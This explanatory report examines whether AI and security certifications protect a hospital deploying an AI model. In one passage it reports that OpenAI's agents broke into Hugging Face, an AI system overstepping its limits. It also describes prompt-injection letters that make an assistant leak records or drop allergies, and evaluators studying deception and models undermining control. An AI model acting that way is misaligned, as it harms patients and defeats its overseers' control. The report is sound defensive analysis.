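AIUC already recommends that banks record much of this for important systems, including test methods, acceptance criteria, findings, repairs and retests. It also warns that if many institutions rely on a few assessors or testing methods, they may share false confidence. An attack that AIUC's scenarios don't cover could work on many certified agents at once. Effort ratings from two unconnected teams would offer some protection but cost roughly twice as much.

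### What a tester can verify more firmly

An attack test can give a firmer result on limits that ordinary software enforces. AIUC illustrates this with an imaginary agent that issues refunds. The company using the agent lets it call only approved tools, limits the transactions and logs each call. A tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority.

Suppose the software rejects any refund above $50 and any more than 20 refunds a day. An auditor can read both rules in the code and confirm the first by requesting refunds of $49.99, $50 and $50.01. The auditor doesn't need thousands of differently worded prompts, because the rule checks only the amount, however the attacker got the model to request it. Even if every attack on the model succeeded, the agent could pay out no more than $1,000 a day.

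The auditor still has to find every way the agent can give out money. If the agent can also issue store credit through another tool with no limit, the rule about refunds protects very little. EchoLeak succeeded through a gap of this kind. But an auditor can list and check all of an agent's tools, which is impossible for all the letters an attacker might write.

Separating data limits the damage in a similar way. If the hospital's software gives the assistant access to one patient's record per request, an attacker who sends 1,000 letters and succeeds once reaches one patient's record. If the assistant can search the whole archive, one successful letter could expose every patient's record. The attack success rate is 0.1% in both cases, so a certificate that reported only that rate would omit the more important difference in how many records the attacker could reach.

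AIUC-1 calls for companies to give an agent access only to the data its task requires and to keep different customers' data apart. Several stricter measures are optional, including one that grants a permission only for the part of a task that needs it and another that stops an agent from silently inheriting the wider permissions of the program that started it. An agent can earn the certificate without either, so a hospital that wants one of them should ask the vendor for it by name.

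## Do certified organisations suffer fewer breaches?

A hospital could worry less about how testers attack an assistant if it knew how often certified services suffer breaches in ordinary use. HITRUST and the British government both publish relevant figures for certificates in general, but these figures compare groups that differ in more than certification.

### HITRUST's 99.62%

According to HITRUST's *Trust Report 2026* (2026), 0.38% of HITRUST-certified environments reported a breach in 2025, down from 0.59% in 2024 and 0.64% in both 2022 and 2023. An environment is the set of systems that a certificate covers. HITRUST also gives a rate of 0.56% "over the prior four years", which matches the average of the yearly rates. An environment certified throughout those four years would therefore have had about a 2.2% chance of at least one reported breach.

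HITRUST does not say how many environments these percentages are based on. If there were 1,000 each year, breaches would have fallen from about six in 2024 to four in 2025, which could easily be chance. If there were 50,000, the same fall in the breach rate would be hard to attribute to chance.

HITRUST learns of breaches in three ways. Its contracts require certificate holders to report them, assessors ask about them a year into a two-year r2 certificate, and HITRUST monitors public sources. The assessors' question is narrow, because HITRUST's rules have them ask management only about breaches that the law required the company to report to a government agency. The one-year e1 and i1 certificates, about a third of the active total, have no midterm check. HITRUST can also suspend or revoke a certificate after a breach, which gives holders a reason not to report one that others are unlikely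 to discover.

The Trust Report does not define a breach, but HITRUST's rules define a data breach as unauthorised access to confidential data, or unauthorised use or disclosure of it, that compromises privacy or security. A receptionist who obtained a summary of a psychiatric file would fit that definition. A hostile letter that made the assistant leave out a drug allergy probably would not, because no data would have reached the wrong person. A vendor could therefore report no breaches even if its assistant was open to this second kind of failure, which is more dangerous to patients.

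For comparison, HITRUST cites four surveys in which 40% to 47% of companies reported a breach. But HITRUST stresses that it certifies specific systems, not companies. A company with 134 separate systems, each with an independent 0.38% chance of a breach in a year, would have a 40% chance of at least one. The whole gap could in principle come from comparing companies with systems. One of the surveys also counts attacks, and HITRUST gives no time period for two others.

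HITRUST has somewhat better evidence from healthcare, where American law requires companies to report breaches of patient data. The government's public register gained 710 breaches in 2025, each affecting at least 500 people. HITRUST checked the 50 largest and found that none had occurred in a certified environment. The strength of this evidence depends on what share of the systems at risk were certified, which HITRUST does not give. If 2% were certified and certification made no difference, there would still be about a 36% chance that none of the 50 breaches occurred in a certified system. If 10% were certified, the chance would be about 0.5%. HITRUST could also have checked the other 660 breaches.

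A fair comparison would need uncertified systems of similar size that hold similar data, and whose owners have the same duty to report.

### Insurance claims under Cyber Essentials

Cyber Essentials is a British government scheme that certifies five basic protections: firewalls, secure settings, control of user accounts, defences against malware and prompt software updates. For the ordinary certificate, a company assesses itself and an outsider reviews its answers. Cyber Essentials Plus adds independent tests.

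In a 2026 campaign, the UK government announced that organisations with Cyber Essentials had made 92% fewer insurance claims in the previous year, "proving it works". Earlier, NCSC's *Annual Review 2022* (2022) reported that certified small and medium-sized companies were 60% less likely to claim. The following year's review gave a figure of 80%, and *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024* (2024), published by IASME, the company that runs the scheme, gave 92%.

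The Cyber Essentials evidence has a better comparison group than HITRUST's. According to Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), the 80% figure compares certified organisations with uncertified holders of the same insurance policy. The NCSC says the data behind the 92% figure come from the provider of the free insurance that comes with the certificate. The government's *Summary of research on the economic impact of cyber attacks* (2025) repeats the 92% figure, but its footnote cites certificate counts and an NCSC web page, not the number of policies or claims.

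Claims are also an imperfect measure of breaches. The free policy pays up to £25,000 and is open only to organisations with a turnover below £20 million. Some of these organisations already have better cover and would presumably claim on that instead. Uncertified holders presumably chose to buy the policy, perhaps because they expected to need it. Assured (2025), a cyber security publication, cites a government finding that insured companies rarely claim even when they could.

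These differences probably inflate the gap, but reporting habits alone are unlikely to explain 92% fewer claims. Small certified organisations probably have fewer costly incidents, but the certificate may not be the reason.

The government had hired Pye Tait Consulting to find out what difference the scheme made. The consultants surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held a certificate. They did not try to measure the effect on breaches, because successful attacks may be rare and organisations are reluctant to disclose them. Holders thought it highly likely they would have adopted the five protections anyway. The consultants suggest that these holders may be overconfident, or "more predisposed to being cyber secure".

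### How certified firms can look safer when the certificate does nothing

Suppose 0.4% of 1,000 careful vendors suffer a breach each year, compared with 2% of 1,000 careless ones. Only the careful vendors get certified, and they change nothing to pass. The certified group then has four breaches a year and the uncertified group has 20. Certified vendors suffer a fifth as many breaches even though certification prevented none, which statisticians call a selection effect.

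The certificate would still be useful to a hospital choosing a vendor. Its vendor would have a 0.4% chance of a breach in a year if it picked from the certified ones, compared with 1.2% if it picked at random from all 2,000. But a hospital that already had a careless vendor would gain nothing by making that vendor get certified, because the vendor's risk would stay at 2%.

The signal also weakens as more customers demand it. Suppose half the careless vendors now get certified too, again without improving anything.

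| Who gets certified | Breaches among certified vendors | Breaches among uncertified vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Careful vendors only | 4 of 1,000 (0.4%) | 20 of 1,000 (2%) |
| Careful vendors and half the careless ones | 14 of 1,500 (0.9%) | 10 of 500 (2%) |

Certified vendors now look only about twice as safe as uncertified ones, and the total is still 24 breaches. A certificate remains a useful signal only if it is hard for careless vendors to get without becoming more careful.

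This kind of selection may be weaker for Cyber Essentials than in the example, because a company that gets certified to win a contract need not be unusually careful. The most common main reason holders gave for first getting certified was that government contracts required it (35%).

There is also evidence that the controls themselves work. Pye Tait Consulting cites a 2015 study by Such and colleagues, in which the five controls mitigated 99% of the vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit from the internet, while none were mitigated without them. This is a good reason to adopt the controls, but it does not show how many certified companies keep them running, or how many would have had them without a certificate.

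The case of the wealth manager St James's Place is closer to a test of certification. The company asked more than 2,800 partner firms to get Cyber Essentials Plus, and the NCSC reports that incidents then fell by around 80%. Selection matters much less here because the request went to careful and careless firms alike. But without a similar group that did not receive the request, nobody can tell how much of the fall would have happened anyway. For instance, if the company acted after an unusually bad year, incidents would probably have fallen the next year even without the request.

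Organisations often act after a security incident. The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026), which interviews the same organisations repeatedly, found that those that had suffered a damaging incident were more likely to have improved their adherence to all five Cyber Essentials controls by the second interview. This can distort a comparison in either direction. In a before-and-after study, a recovery that was already likely may look like an effect of the certificate. A survey that asks certified companies about past breaches may make the certificate look useless, because the breaches led them to get certified.

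### When a seal attracts less trustworthy companies

Selection can also make certified companies look worse. In *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications and Search Results*, Edelman (2011) studied seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors. Sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one.

Edelman's comparison, reported in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, covered more than 500,000 popular websites. Edelman judged the sites using data from SiteAdvisor, whose automated tests included checking downloads for spyware and entering a new email address into each site's forms to see whether spam followed. By this measure, 5.4% of the TRUSTe-certified sites were untrustworthy. The difference persisted when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites, so it cannot be fully explained by simple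 sites having no use for a seal. Edelman disclosed being a member of SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

Edelman's explanation is that TRUSTe did not check applicants thoroughly. A seal that is easy to get attracts dubious sites, because they gain a lot from it while sites with a good reputation gain little. An earlier version of the study, *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, contrasts TRUSTe with BBBOnline, a competitor with somewhat stricter requirements.

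TRUSTe (2006) rejected the finding, replying that 12% of applicants failed on average and that every certified site had first had to change its policies, practices or website. Both sides could be right, because a certifier can improve every site it accepts and still certify a group that is worse than average if the applicants were bad enough to begin with. TRUSTe's standards also concerned privacy and informed choice, which SiteAdvisor's tests only partly measured.

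A 2006 web seal is much weaker than a SOC 2 examination or an r2 assessment, so the result does not apply directly to them. But it does mean a hospital shouldn't assume that a certificate is even a mildly good sign. A cheap, quick AI certificate could appeal most to vendors that have no other way to win trust.

Comparable breach data for ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2 are harder to find. *The stock market impact of information security* (2019) lists a lower probability of breaches among the potential benefits of ISO/IEC 27001 and Cyber Essentials, but it studies share prices, which reflect investors' expectations. In Pye Tait Consulting's survey, 42% of the 53 organisations that held ISO/IEC 27001 but not Cyber Essentials said they met only some of the five basic controls. This is limited evidence that an organisation can hold an ISO certificate without meeting all five.

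### What is known about AI services

There is not even a flawed breach rate for AI-certified systems. HITRUST does not report a separate rate for systems with its AI certification, and AIUC-1 is too new to have a long record.

Sanmi Koyejo, who leads Stanford's Trustworthy AI Research Lab, said in March 2026 that no large long-term study had compared incident rates between organisations that use technically specific frameworks and those that rely on broader governance. In Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up*, he calls the security of AI agents "too nascent for that kind of controlled comparison". No such study appears to have come out since. Koyejo's lab contributed to a briefing by the AIUC-1 Consortium, and he co-founded Virtue AI, an AI security company. His admission is more credible because he would have gained from claiming that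 the evidence existed.

Koyejo still expects specific controls to help, as multi-factor authentication did in ordinary security. That is plausible, but it is a reason to adopt the controls whether or not anyone certifies them. Koyejo says early adopters report faster purchasing, clearer preparation for audits and easier deployment in regulated industries, which could all occur without any reduction in breaches.

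### The data a real comparison would need

Researchers would need incident reports from certified and uncertified vendors that use the same definition of an incident. For AI services, that definition should include answers changed by an attacker as well as leaked data. Researchers would also need a public list of certificates with their dates and scopes, to tell whether an incident hit a certified service or another part of the same company. The list should keep expired and revoked certificates, because otherwise a vendor that lost its certificate after a breach would disappear from it.

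Comparing breach rates also takes a long time when breaches are rare. Suppose the yearly breach rate is *p*₁ without certification and *p*₂ with it. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)² services observed for a year. If certification halved the rate from 1% to 0.5%, each group would need about 4,700 services. With only 500 per group, the study would take more than nine years, and both the models and the certificates would have changed greatly by then.

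Counting smaller, more frequent incidents would be much quicker. If 10% of uncertified services and 5% of certified ones had a confirmed prompt injection each year, about 430 services per group would be enough to detect the difference, and the study could finish within a year. But vendors would have to look equally hard for such incidents, because a certified vendor with better logs might find more of them and appear less secure.

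The selection effect would remain even with more data, so researchers would still need a suitable comparison group. They could compare vendors certified this year with vendors that have applied but must wait until next year, since both groups wanted the certificate. A lottery for funded certification would be better still. IASME reports that a funded programme helped 311 small and vulnerable organisations get Cyber Essentials Plus for free. If a larger programme for AI vendors had more applicants than places, its organisers could choose participants at random, much as UC San Diego Health assigned its staff to phishing training, and track breaches among all the applicants.

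## Can customers trust the auditor who signs?

If auditors had not done the work they signed for, we could learn little about certification from even a perfect comparison of breach rates. The hospital's vendor chooses its own SOC 2 auditor, negotiates the fee and can hire a different firm next year. An auditor who reports many failures may lose the vendor's business. The hospital relies on the report but didn't pay for it, and will probably never contact an auditor who overlooks failures.

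Vendors often want a SOC 2 report mainly to win sales. Constantin (2026) describes in *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what’s actually killing* how Scytale, a compliance software company, used billboards and an LED truck at New York's Tech Week to warn start-ups that they were losing deals without SOC 2. A vendor in that position has good reason to prefer the quickest auditor. The hospital may not notice the difference, because organisations can find it hard to judge a SOC 2 report on its face, as Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* acknowledges.

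### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran the best experiment on this problem with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, plants there that were likely to pollute heavily had been required to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the plant and the regulator.

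The system had formal safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their approval every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify firms that filed false reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

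The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers put about half of them, chosen at random, under a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
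- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also repeated readings at some of the plants under the old system and found that auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. The new system made such false reports 80% less likely. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and those firms reported more honestly under the new one, so they had been able to measure pollution correctly all along.

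About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties.

The experiment made all four changes at once, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Repeat checks have little effect if auditors can still win business by being lenient, and random assignment does not help if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

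Security audits differ from Gujarat's pollution audits in two ways. First, some of their findings depend on judgment. A second team can recheck whether a vendor closed former employees' accounts on time, just as it can remeasure a chimney's emissions, but two honest auditors may disagree about whether a risk assessment was good enough. Second, the hospital can only take its business elsewhere, whereas Gujarat's regulator could have a plant's electricity cut off.

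An ordinary SOC 2 examination has none of the four features. The vendor picks and pays the auditor, nobody routinely repeats a random share of the tests on the vendor's systems, and the auditor earns no bonus for accuracy. HITRUST comes closer because it checks a sample of its assessors' scores, but the vendor still hires the assessor.

### The AICPA's warnings about fast reports

In February 2026 the AICPA's own magazine, Journal of Accountancy, warned in *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* that the market was pushing auditors towards speed. Dozens of companies now sell software that collects evidence for SOC 2 examinations. According to the article, some promise results in weeks or even hours and refer customers to networks of accounting firms, so a few firms with few SOC examiners may sign large numbers of reports. Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman describes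 reports that are identical except for the client's logo. A rushed auditor may also accept the client's word on matters that need testing.

*SOC engagements*, an April article on ethics in the Journal of Accountancy, identifies contract terms that can compromise an auditor's independence, such as those that let a toolmaker set the audit fee as part of a package, impose a fixed deadline or charge the auditor for access to evidence. An auditor that gets most of its clients from one toolmaker has a reason to please that toolmaker as well as the vendor it is auditing.

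In May the AICPA gave new instructions to peer reviewers, the accountants who inspect other firms' work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that reading one SOC 2 file is often not enough. If there are warning signs, such as deadlines that look unreasonable, reviewers may need to select several examinations, often about five, by different partners. They then compare the reports with each other and with the previous year's, looking for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. If a firm has not adapted its work to each client, the reviewer will probably classify the examinations as "nonconforming", and the firm may have to change its quality system or have outsiders review its work. AICPA staff also planned to start contacting the leaders of scheduled reviews early in the process from 1 June.

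Peer review is the closest SOC 2 comes to the repeat checks in Gujarat, but peer reviewers compare documents, while the engineers in Gujarat took new measurements. Reviewers would therefore be suspicious of five identical reports but might miss invented ones whose details differ.

The toolmakers reply that their software makes SOC 2 cheaper and more accessible. They have a point, and the AICPA's own experts partly accept it. A tool that connects to a vendor's systems can collect evidence directly, so the client doesn't have to send dozens of screenshots. It could also check every software change in a year, instead of a small sample that might miss the failures. A cheaper audit may allow a small, careful start-up to get a report and avoid losing a hospital's business to a larger competitor.

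The accountants who issue the warnings also have a commercial interest, because the fast firms undercut them on price. Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's working group on SOC 2, says mid-sized firms face "intense fee pressures". The warnings may still be right, but a low price or a short timetable alone does not prove that an audit is bad.

### The accusations against Delve

Delve, founded in 2023, sells compliance software that it advertises as automated by AI. It reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). In late 2025 an anonymous email told a few hundred of its customers that their audit reports had leaked through a spreadsheet and were fraudulent.

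Sherry reported for Inc. that an anonymous author published a long attack on Delve on 18 March 2026. The author, DeepDelver (2026), claims in *Delve* to work for one of the company's customers and to have investigated with people from others. DeepDelver mainly alleges that Delve gave customers ready-made evidence of board meetings, tests and procedures that never took place, and wrote the auditors' conclusions itself. DeepDelver also says that two audit firms handled more than 99% of recent customers and approved the reports without independent checks. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports a further allegation that some conclusions were written before the audit period ended. According to Blasting News' *Delve sotto accusa per 'fake compliance'* (2026), 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports allegedly used almost the same text.

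DeepDelver also says that Delve cut its price for SOC 2 from $15,000 to $6,000 during negotiations and included ISO/IEC 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if both audits had cost nothing, that would leave $30 an hour for the testers. As in Gujarat, a price below the cost of the work is a reason for suspicion, though a start-up with investors' money may also sell at a loss to win customers. DeepDelver admits that the customer knowingly adopted inaccurate security policies because nobody had time to rewrite them. That admission is more credible than the accusations because it embarrasses the accuser, and it suggests that an audited company may not want a strict audit either.

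Delve denied the allegations on 20 March. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* says that the company does not issue reports, that licensed auditors test the controls independently, and that customers can bring their own auditor. It describes the ready-made documents as templates for customers to edit, and says that reports naturally resemble each other when companies adopt the same standard controls.

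The last argument is reasonable for lists of controls, but it would not explain identical test results at companies with different systems. Delve itself says that customers also receive a draft report before the auditors test the controls. This could be harmless if the draft contains only the system description, which management must write anyway, but the testing would be a formality if the draft already contained the auditor's findings.

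Delve's tone changed over the next two weeks. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik, the chief executive, apologised and said the company had fallen short of its own standard. He announced that Delve was removing some audit firms from its network and halting automation that involved the auditors' work. Delve also offered all active customers free new audits and penetration tests. Kaushik also blamed a cyberattack by someone who had bought the product under false pretences, and said some of the claims were fabricated. On 4 April, according to Infinity Compliance, Delve confirmed that it had parted ways with its backer, the start-up accelerator Y Combinator.

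The apology and the loss of a backer don't prove fraud. The cyberattack, if it happened, doesn't rule it out, because stolen documents can be genuine, and Kaushik identifies the leaked spreadsheet as Delve's own audit-tracking file. In May 2026, Mondaq still described the matter as unresolved, and no court, regulator or accounting body appears to have published a finding since.

The new audits could provide some of the missing evidence if Delve published how many customers failed controls that their first reports had passed. Customers may have fixed problems in the meantime, so a clean second audit would not prove that the first was accurate. A false report also doesn't prove that a company is insecure. Scape, a Delve customer, says in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) that its controls exist and operate independently of Delve.

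### The malicious LiteLLM releases

On 24 March, four days after Delve's denial, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a program that gives developers one interface to more than 100 AI models. If the hospital's vendor used it to switch between model providers, LiteLLM would handle the vendor's API keys.

The attack began with Trivy, a tool that scans software for known vulnerabilities. TechInformed reports that on 19 March someone used compromised credentials to publish malicious versions of it. LiteLLM ran Trivy automatically when preparing its own releases and had not fixed ("pinned") the version it used. The credentials for publishing LiteLLM were stored in the same environment and did not expire. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the attacker then probably used stolen credentials to bypass the normal release process and upload versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8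 directly to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software.

Both versions searched the computer for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, then sent what they found to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. Version 1.82.8 ran whenever Python started, even if nobody used LiteLLM. A bug in the malicious code caused a crash, which led to the code's discovery. PyPI blocked both versions after about 40 minutes.

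The attack could reach anyone who installed LiteLLM from PyPI during that time without specifying a safe version. It could also reach people who had never chosen LiteLLM, because other AI tools install it automatically. It did not affect customers of LiteLLM's cloud service or users of its official Docker image, a ready-to-run package whose dependencies were pinned to specific versions.

LiteLLM's update does not give the number of victims. A week later, PyPI recorded about 3.48 million LiteLLM downloads in a day, an average of roughly 97,000 every 40 minutes. That figure includes every version and many automated downloads, so the number of organisations that received the malicious code may be much lower.

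LiteLLM's website advertised SOC 2 Type II and ISO/IEC 27001 certification. TechInformed cites a TechCrunch report that Delve had handled the earlier certification work. On 30 March LiteLLM announced that it would seek new certification with Vanta, another compliance software company, and find its own independent auditors, but did not mention Delve. TechInformed does not specify which systems the earlier audits covered, so it is unclear whether they included the process for publishing the free package. It is also unclear whether any of the allegations against Delve apply to LiteLLM's own reports.

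### Would an honest audit have stopped the attack?

If an entirely independent auditor had examined LiteLLM's release process in early March, they would probably have asked whether the company scanned its software for vulnerabilities. LiteLLM could have shown that it ran Trivy, and it would have passed the test because Trivy had not yet been compromised. Less than three weeks later, the attacker got in through Trivy.

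An honest auditor might still have noticed other weaknesses. LiteLLM blamed the extent of the damage on the shared environment, the permanent publishing credentials and the unpinned copy of Trivy. Auditors have long examined how companies store and replace credentials, so a competent one could well have objected to the permanent ones. But SOC 2 lets the company choose its controls, and an auditor who faithfully checked the stated controls might not have asked about version pinning. The Docker image was unaffected because LiteLLM had pinned the versions there, so the company already knew the remedy but hadn't applied it everywhere.

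The two scandals are therefore separate evidence. If the allegations against Delve are true, customers cannot assume that a signed report reflects real testing. The attack on LiteLLM would be a warning even if every auditor involved had been honest.

### AIUC's several roles

Besides attacking the agents it certifies, AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, issues the certificate and sells the insurance based on it. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser cites security researcher Zack Korman's argument that this combination creates a conflict of interest at every step. For example, AIUC could make the standard easier to pass to sell more certificates and policies, and no outside accreditation body would have to approve the change.

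Zeltser adds that the vendor still chooses its auditor and decides which agent to submit. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so a vendor with a risky booking tool could have a simpler part of its product certified. Schellman says it does not advise the companies it audits. That removes one conflict of interest, but Schellman still depends on vendors to hire it and on AIUC to accredit it.

Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings. Companies pay the agencies that rate them, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Strobl and Xia on two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more where the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

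AIUC's founders reply that they have an incentive credit rating agencies lacked, because losses on certified agents would hit AIUC directly. Rune Kvist, its chief executive, told Fortune (2025) that insurance creates financial incentives to reduce risk and that insurers can require companies to take certain steps. This would be a strong answer if AIUC paid the claims, because a lax certificate would then cost it money.

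### Who pays when a certified agent fails

Other companies appear to bear most of the losses. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), which relies on unnamed media reports, describes AIUC as an underwriting agent. It designs and prices the policies, while a licensed insurer pays the claims. Mindgard names Beazley as one insurer. AIUC earns a commission on the premiums and possibly another if claims stay low.

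Mindgard sells security testing, so its account needs support from other sources. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* lists AIUC among three coverholders at Lloyd's, the London insurance market. A coverholder writes policies on behalf of insurers there. According to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), traditional insurers back AIUC's policy for ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents.

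Suppose, using invented numbers, that a vendor pays a premium of $500,000. AIUC keeps 15%, or $75,000, and gets another $25,000 if there are no large claims. If the agent then causes a covered loss of $10 million, the insurer pays all of it and AIUC loses its $25,000 bonus. If lax testing raised the chance of such a claim by one percentage point, the expected cost would be $100,000 to the insurer and $250 to AIUC. AIUC's commission would be far larger than its own expected loss.

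AIUC would still have a reason to be careful, because an insurer that kept losing money could demand stricter tests or end the partnership. That threat is probably a stronger incentive than the bonus, but it could take years to work, because the insurer could not tell from one year's claims whether AIUC had been careless or unlucky. If AIUC properly tested 100 insured agents and each had a 1% chance of a claim in a year, there would be about a 26% chance of two or more claims. If lax testing doubled each agent's risk to 2%, there would still be about a 13% chance of no claims that year.

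The incentive also applies only to insured losses. Companies can get the certificate without buying a policy, and when an uninsured agent fails, AIUC loses no commission. TBPN Digest describes the ElevenLabs policy as covering data leaks and financial losses from invented facts. If the hospital's vendor had a similar policy, the policy might not pay for harm to a patient whose allergy the assistant left out.

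AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes requiring AI developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers risk their own money on their assessments. By that reasoning, the insurer behind an AIUC policy has a better motive than AIUC to check the agent. The insurer could use Gujarat's method by hiring an unconnected team to repeat a random fifth of AIUC's attack tests without notice, to learn whether AIUC's testing was reliable before claims arrived.

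## What evidence could a customer use besides a certificate?

A hospital that doubts a certificate can look for other evidence. Some of it exists only if a model provider gives outsiders access, which a single hospital can do little to influence. The hospital can get other evidence itself by writing rights into its contract or testing the assistant with hostile letters.

### Audits with deeper access

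Brundage and colleagues grade audits of leading AI developers by how much the auditor has to take on trust. The table summarises their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), with the costs and dates they estimated in January 2026.

| Level | Duration | Main access | Rough cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several model versions over the API, with safety filters on or off; some internal information | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
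| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Part of the model's internals; samples of training and test logs; incident records; staff interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Years | All models and training data; any decision or relevant employee; continuous monitoring | Several million a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware and surprise inspections | Several million a year | Possibly late 2027 |

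The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 were based on the assumption that large investments would begin soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for the most capable AI systems and want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 in the near future.

An AAL-1 auditor tests the model but largely accepts what the company says about itself. An AAL-2 auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests, so the hospital could put more trust in the attack success rates the company publishes. The auditor also checks that the model under audit is the one customers use. But an AAL-2 auditor still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone, and can miss problems in systems outside the sample.

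Few vendors of hospital software could pay for such an audit. Even AAL-1 would cost at least 20 times the $15,000 that Delve's accuser says the company first asked for SOC 2. A vendor with 40 hospitals as customers would have to recover $7,500 to $15,000 from each. Brundage and colleagues also designed the levels for companies that develop the most advanced models, so an auditor would have to adapt them to an app built on another company's model.

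### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. The six have company computers, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the hidden text. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company made this arrangement because it cannot publish some of the evidence about its models without helping malicious actors or competitors.

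Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom than METR. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs approval to publish. Even METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. The ban on customer data keeps METR from reading the hospital's letters, but it probably also prevents METR from checking for letters that Anthropic should have deleted.

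OpenAI announced narrower arrangements with four organisations on 16 November. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

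The assessors publish their own reports, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. This is still an improvement on the arrangement METR (2026) disclosed in June, under which OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. Apollo Research also won the right to explain publicly what limited its work.

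Critics object mainly that the evaluators have too little access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that they would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, points out that none of them can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

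Too little time may limit an assessor as much as too little access. Three outside researchers investigated after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had six days on site and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than people.

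These arrangements cover a few model providers and focus mainly on whether the models pursue goals of their own. None of the assessors visits the hospital's vendor or checks whether a referral letter can cause the vendor's summaries to omit an allergy.

### A method for ordinary AI systems

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026), from Carnegie Mellon University, describes a method that an outside assessor could use on such a product. It includes a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage, interview questions for everyone involved, a rubric of good practice and a report template. The assessor examines data, models and test results as well as procedures. The assessor also interviews users and people the system affects, who at the hospital would include doctors and patients.

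The researchers tried the method on two systems in use: a tool that labels business documents at a large company and one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts. They report that the method worked in both organisations and revealed problems specific to each system. They learned that assessors need flexibility and that the timing of an assessment matters.

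This evidence is encouraging but early. The designers ran both trials themselves, and the six experts only judged how useful the method seemed. Kim and colleagues do not claim to have shown that better procedures cause better results, which would take long studies of many systems. For now, a hospital could use the interview questions and rubric in its own review of a vendor.

### Published results and reported flaws

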